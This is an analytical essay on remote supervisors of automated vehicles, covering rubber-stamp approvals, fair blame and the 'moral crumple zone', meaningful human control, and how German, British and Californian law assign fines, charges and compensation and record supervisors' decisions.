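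Supervisors will notice some mistakes that reviewers miss, but they have to be willing to report them. Aurora promises not to punish employees who report safety concerns, and investigates how an error came about before changing its tools or procedures. After a mistake, Waymo decertifies a supervisor until she has had more training. This protects the next passenger, but gives her a reason to keep quiet about an error that only she has noticed. It would be better to treat an error she reports herself more leniently than one a reviewer discovers.

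An operator can also look for signs that approval has become automatic:

- A supervisor approves faster than she could have looked at the scene.
- She spends as long on a difficult junction as on an empty street.
- She never opens the recording or the rear view.
- She hardly ever refuses or answers that she can't tell.
- She approves planted cases that she ought to refuse.

Speed alone is weak evidence of how well people decide, because they become faster with experience. The approval rate can be more informative. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are unwarranted and a supervisor approves 995, at least 95 of her approvals must be wrong. In service, nobody knows exactly how many proposals are unwarranted, but reviewing a sample gives an estimate.

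If many supervisors make the same mistake, the prompt may be unclear, or the vehicle may be proposing manoeuvres it should never propose. Retraining supervisors one at a time is unlikely to solve either problem. The operator should instead withdraw that type of request, keep the vehicles waiting where this is safe, and test a new version before using it.

Undetected errors can also spread into the software. According to Motional's letter, paths its supervisors have reviewed can become training data, so that vehicles need less help in future. If supervisors approve unsafe paths out of habit, the vehicles may learn to take them without requesting help.

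## Who answers for the decision

Even a well-trained supervisor will sometimes approve a manoeuvre that injures somebody. The police and the insurers will ask who was responsible, and the easiest answer is the supervisor who approved it.

Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish five meanings of "responsible". Two concern the future: having an obligation, and being able and willing to meet it. The other three concern the past. *Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and one's own part in it, *culpability* is being open to blame or punishment, and *liability* is facing legal consequences such as having to pay compensation. A supervisor may owe an explanation for sending a vehicle round the lorry without deserving blame for it. Her employer may owe the injured person money even if nobody deserves blame.

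### The argument

The case against blaming the person who pressed the button is about culpability:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a decision only if she could have known the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise in the time she had.
2. Handing her the decision gives her the authority to make it, but not necessarily the facts or the time.
3. So if she gets the decision without enough time and information, the handover moves the blame to her without moving the responsibility.

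"Could have known" covers more than what a person actually knew. A supervisor who never opened the rear view could still have known about the cyclist behind the vehicle. The condition also doesn't excuse a level 3 driver who couldn't act in time because she fell asleep, since she could have stayed awake.

The person deciding can also have enough time but too little information, or the reverse. A driver who gets control back two seconds before a curve may see exactly what is wrong but be unable to do anything about it. A supervisor may have a minute to decide but only an image in which a motorcyclist is six pixels wide.

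The conclusion doesn't show that anybody else is to blame. A developer, too, is culpable only if he could have known the facts and acted otherwise. For short handovers he usually could, since the curve experiment with two seconds' warning dates from 2008. But some failures are hard to foresee. Bonnefon and colleagues call the result a "culpability gap", in which somebody suffers harm and nobody can legitimately be blamed.

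An investigator could test whether a supervisor had a fair chance of deciding correctly by giving 20 other trained supervisors the same picture, prompt and time limit, without telling them how the manoeuvre ended. If only one of the 20 approves it, the original supervisor was probably careless. If 15 do, the picture, the prompt or the time limit is a more likely cause of the error. Such a small group can settle only the clear cases. If 10 of the 20 approve, the share of all such supervisors who would approve could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a common error may be careless, because a whole control room can get into the habit of ignoring the rear view.

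### Three objections

Some traffic offences do not require fault. In Britain, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if she believed she was below it. The law could treat a supervisor's wrong approval the same way.

Speeding fines are easy to accept because they are mostly small and drivers can check their speed, but a supervisor can't check a part of the road that no camera shows. Suppose 20 supervisors make a total of one wrong approval a day, and each wrong approval brings a €100 fine. If the supervisors pay, each loses about €1,825 a year, and the operator has no financial reason to improve a bad prompt. Fining the operator would be more sensible. A no-fault fine can be good policy, but it doesn't prove that whoever pays it was to blame.

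People also accept risks when they take on a role. The supervisor applied for her job and is paid for it, and the buyer of a level 3 car agreed to take over when asked. These roles carry duties, such as staying awake, learning the local rules and refusing to judge a picture that is too dark, and it is fair to blame somebody who neglects them. But people can accept only the risks they know about, and few car buyers know how long it takes to understand a street after looking up. An employment contract can settle who pays, but it can't change what the supervisor was able to see, and the injured motorcyclist never agreed to take these risks.

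A harder objection to answer is that the supervisor can always refuse. If she knows too little, she can leave the vehicle standing behind the lorry, so by approving anyway she has chosen to take the risk.

On a straight, quiet street this is correct. If the screen shades most of the oncoming lane grey and she approves a particular gap in the traffic, she deserves blame. But refusing isn't always safe, for example just after a bend or with an ambulance in the queue. She also has no reason to refuse if the picture looks clear but leaves out a cyclist. In the Austin school bus case, the supervisor answered a factual question and may not have realised that "No" would send the car past the bus.

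A driver in the car often cannot avoid breaking a rule by doing nothing. If a level 2 car fails to brake for a red light, it will drive through the light unless the driver intervenes.

Employers can also discourage supervisors from refusing, for example by measuring handling time when a refusal takes longer than an approval. An operator that wants to hold supervisors responsible for their approvals should first make refusing quick and free of penalties, and make sure the vehicle has stopped somewhere it can stay.

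### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest person, whether or not she had a fair chance to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology.

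One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot could not work without their readings. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

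Flight 447 is an imperfect example of the argument about time and information, because Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. A fair chance to act otherwise therefore also requires skill, which a level 3 driver who now rarely drives may also lose through lack of practice.

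Elish's account of certification also applies to takeover requests. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If she then fails, the autopilot has not malfunctioned according to its certificate, and only the pilot can be blamed. The same reasoning could benefit the manufacturer of a car that gives its driver ten seconds. Suppose the car hands over behind the lorry, and after 11 seconds the driver pulls out and hits a motorcyclist. The manufacturer can point out that she had the full ten seconds, even though nobody has shown that ten seconds are enough for this decision.

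A single tap can also shift responsibility to the driver. Elish describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve an automated lane change by using the turn signal. If a driver approves a path round the lorry this way, she answers for the manoeuvre, even if she had time to check very little of the road.

Other drivers can end up in the crumple zone too. Elish suspects that some people who ran into the back of Google's test cars took the blame for a shared failure, because the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected. The same could happen to a driver who comes round the bend and hits an automated vehicle waiting for permission to pass the lorry.

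Her example from the road is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. However, police believed the driver had been streaming a television programme, so she is a poor example of somebody who had no chance to prevent a crash. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges. She should have been watching the road, but Uber had also given her a monitoring task, which people do badly.

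Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed a computer error rather than the technicians, partly because investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

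In an experiment reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined whether the public makes allowances for a driver who has to take over immediately. Participants blamed mainly the driver, even though they recognised that she was less able to avoid the crash. A jury may therefore understand her difficulty and still blame her. The study concerned people in the driving seat, so it is uncertain whether the public would judge a remote supervisor more leniently.

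### Meaningful human control

The same problem arose earlier in the debate on autonomous weapons, where armies could claim to have kept control simply by putting an operator somewhere in the process. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too lax because the operator often has too little knowledge and time, and tends to accept whatever the system suggests. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person may be ineffective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Scale is also a problem on the road, where there are about 43 robotaxis for every supervisor on duty.

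Critics therefore demanded *meaningful human control*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) drew on the debate about free will to give the phrase a philosophical basis, and set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a "proper moral understanding" of what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to AI, quotes both conditions.

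When a vehicle is stuck behind a lorry, an ambulance in the queue is a reason to cross the line, and a child in front of the lorry is a reason to wait. The vehicle satisfies the tracking condition to the extent that its behaviour responds to such reasons. It does not satisfy the condition if it waits for an hour whether or not there is an ambulance, or if it pulls out whenever somebody taps "approve".

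According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking, which means responding to the right reasons, doesn't depend mainly on a person causing each movement. A vehicle could do this without asking anybody, while a remote driver with a narrow, delayed picture might do it badly even while at the controls. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons count. A vehicle that crosses sooner because its passenger is in a hurry is following a human reason that the European expert group rejects.

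Tracing fails if the supervisor thinks she is only labelling an obstacle and the engineer assumes she is checking the oncoming lane. Each relies on the other, and neither understands what the vehicle will do. If the engineer does understand, and knows the supervisor doesn't, it is fair to blame him for the design of the prompt.

The account is more useful for finding faults in a system than for dividing blame between people. The tracing condition requires only one person with a proper understanding, but after a crash, several people may each have understood a part. Neither condition specifies how much time or image resolution the supervisor needs.

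### Recommendations 17 and 19

Santoni de Sio was also the rapporteur of the European expert group, and its Recommendation 19 resembles the tracing condition. Under it, companies and policymakers should make sure that at least one person in the chain of design, control and use has enough power and knowledge, and knows that others may hold her responsible. Everyone in the chain should also have a fair opportunity to learn the skills to prevent mistakes.

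The recommendation warns against both impunity for avoidable harm and *scapegoating*, which means blaming people who did not have a fair capacity and opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. The group's example of scapegoating is blaming a user for a crash after a "split-second handover of control". Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that companies should not deploy technology that doesn't fit the abilities of the people available. By that reasoning, an operator whose queue leaves each supervisor five seconds per request should take vehicles off the road rather than discipline the supervisors for their errors.

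Recommendation 17 addresses the problem that people may know their duties and still be unable or unwilling to carry them out. It calls for training and licensing that prepare users for their new tasks, and for rewards for employees who take responsibility on their own initiative. The group is concerned about staff who keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs.

A company's response to a supervisor who reports that a prompt is misleading shows whether it has such a culture. If her manager thanks her and has the prompt rewritten, others will report problems too. The recommendation doesn't include a way to measure this, but an operator could publish how many prompts it has changed because a supervisor complained.

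### Fines, charges and compensation

The table shows who probably bears the consequences in three legal systems when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule and a person has approved the violation or taken over.

| Situation | Fine for the breach | Criminal charge after an injury | Compensation | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: driver takes over and crosses the line | Driver | Driver, if negligent | Keeper and driver, through the insurer | How long she may look around first |
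| Germany: remote supervisor approves | Probably nobody, if she met the legal conditions | Anyone whose negligence contributed | Keeper, through the insurer | Whether an authority can fine her like a driver |
| Britain: user-in-charge | Nobody in the car until the transition period ends, then the user | The same | Insurer first | Whether approving a manoeuvre counts as controlling the car |
| Britain: nobody in charge on board | No driver to fine; the regulator deals with the companies | Unclear for the supervisor | Insurer first | The supervisor's own position |
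| California: driverless vehicle | No set penalty; the manufacturer gets a notice | Unclear for the supervisor | Ordinary claims, mainly against the company | Whether notices lead to sanctions |

Under § 1a(4) of the German Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), a person who switches on an automated function remains the driver even while the car steers. If she takes over and crosses a solid line, she can be given the usual fine unless she can show that she had to cross it to avoid a danger.

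The German ban on crossing a solid line applies to drivers, and a vehicle with a remote supervisor has no driver. The supervisor has a duty to approve a manoeuvre that meets the legal conditions, so it would be strange to fine her for doing so. But if she approved it while the video was frozen, she ignored those conditions. If someone was injured, a prosecutor could charge her with negligence, since this offence is not limited to drivers.

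The German conditions partly match the argument about blame, because a supervisor must not approve anything without adequate data. But a prosecutor could also use them against her by arguing that she should have noticed the gap in the data and refused.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the operator, must ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks (§ 1f(1) no. 3), so a keeper that employs too few supervisors breaches its own duty. Under § 7, the keeper must also compensate injured people regardless of fault, and its compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor. The manufacturer must assess the risks, offer training and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, which include supplying the data for judging the situation. If 15 out of 20 supervisors misread the same picture, investigators should look at that declaration first.

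A court's decision is harder to predict if the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor all contributed to the injury, for example if the manufacturer's screen hid part of the road, the keeper had too few staff and the supervisor hurried. The injured person would get compensation anyway, but the uncertainty matters to a supervisor who faces a criminal charge.

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) protects the *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. While an authorised system drives, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for the driving instead. The official text of August 2024 marks the protection as not yet in force.

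In Britain, a takeover request is called a "transition demand". Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the user-in-charge until the end of a "transition period" to take control. Her immunity ends with that period even if she has not taken control, except where the vehicle breaches a particular kind of authorisation requirement. If she takes control earlier, she stops being a user-in-charge and answers for her own driving from then on.

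Suppose a car stops at a traffic light that is stuck on red and gives its user ten seconds to take over. If she takes over after two, she gives up eight seconds of immunity. Using all ten to look around keeps her immune for longer and will probably lead to a better decision. This incentive is good for decisions about breaking a rule, but less good when something is going wrong and she ought to take the wheel at once.

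The Act also covers the consequences of what the vehicle did before she took over. If it steers into the oncoming lane and hands her control beside the lorry, and she collides two seconds later, she remains immune unless her own driving fell below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". This comes close to a test of whether she could have acted otherwise in the time she had. Courts have yet to decide how much allowance to make for someone who has just looked up from a book.

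A user who claims immunity must prove that she was in charge and that the transition period had not ended, so she depends on the car's records. If the car stops itself behind the lorry and she walks away, she may also become liable for where it is standing.

The legal position of someone who only approves a breach is unclear. Under the Act's wording, a user-in-charge who taps "approve" may keep her immunity, unless a court decides that tapping counts as controlling the vehicle. A remote supervisor can't be a user-in-charge, because she isn't in the vehicle. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a licensed operator has to oversee vehicles without a user-in-charge, but this doesn't settle whether an employee of the operator who approves a manoeuvre could be guilty of a driving offence. Compensation is simpler. According to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving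 cars* (2024), insurers pay the injured person first and then recover the money.

California has focused on manufacturers. Until recently, police there had no equivalent of a traffic ticket for a driverless vehicle. The Miami Herald and Inside Global Tech report that since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

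The notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose her licence. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) warns that a manufacturer may lose its permit for failing to submit a notice, which is a clearer consequence than the violation itself carries. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet, hours or operating area for safety reasons, but it is unclear how many notices would lead it to do so.

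This system avoids scapegoating the supervisor. But a notice must include only the violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the automated technology was on. It doesn't have to include whether a person approved the manoeuvre. If supervisors in one centre kept approving the same breach, the DMV might see only what looked like unrelated violations.

### What the records leave out

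An investigator can tell whether a supervisor had enough time and information only if somebody stored the details. Section 1g of the German Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position and speed, the weather, the latency and bandwidth of the connection, the times when supervisors released manoeuvres, and all commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. The keeper must store this data when a supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when something disrupts its operation.

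The list covers what the supervisor sends to the vehicle but not what she receives from it, such as the camera picture, the wording of the prompt and the proposed path as she saw it. It also omits how long she looked. The authorities may also collect her name and qualifications. After a crash, they could find out who approved the manoeuvre and when, but perhaps not whether the motorcyclist was visible on her screen. She could easily be blamed on the basis of such a record, and would have little evidence with which to defend herself.

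It is also unclear whether a refusal or an unanswered request counts as an intervention. If refusals don't count, the data may not show when a supervisor has refused the same manoeuvre twice before a colleague approved it.

California's new reports have a different gap. Companies must report how long a vehicle was immobilised in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but only if someone had to retrieve or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut. Under this definition, the company would have had to report fewer than 64 of them, because the vehicles drove on by themselves after the rest. The DMV would therefore have learned little about vehicles that waited a long time for an answer.

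Storing what the supervisor saw would take little space. One minute of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 37.5 megabytes. An operator that stored one minute for each of 1,000 requests a day would need less than 14 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large hard disk. The record should also include the prompt, the vehicle's detections, the views she opened, and when she opened and answered the request.

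The main drawback is the loss of privacy. The video would show passers-by, number plates and children boarding a school bus. A log of everything the supervisor looked at would also let her employer monitor her all day. Blurring faces would help the passers-by, but it could remove the evidence that a police officer was looking at the vehicle when he waved.

The German rules already require the authorities to delete the data as soon as they no longer need them, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service. The first recordings from a vehicle that runs for eight years could therefore be kept for eleven. A shorter period would be enough for most video, which an operator could delete after three months unless there had been a crash, a complaint or a police notice.

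After an accident, people who need the stored data to pursue a legal claim or defend against one can demand them from the vehicle's keeper (§ 1g(7)). This should help an injured motorcyclist, and probably a supervisor he sues. It is less clear that the supervisor could use this right to defend herself against a criminal charge, so the law should give her access to the recording of her own decision.

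Companies also shouldn't be the only ones who decide which part of a recording others see. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian for 20 feet (6 m) after another car knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began.
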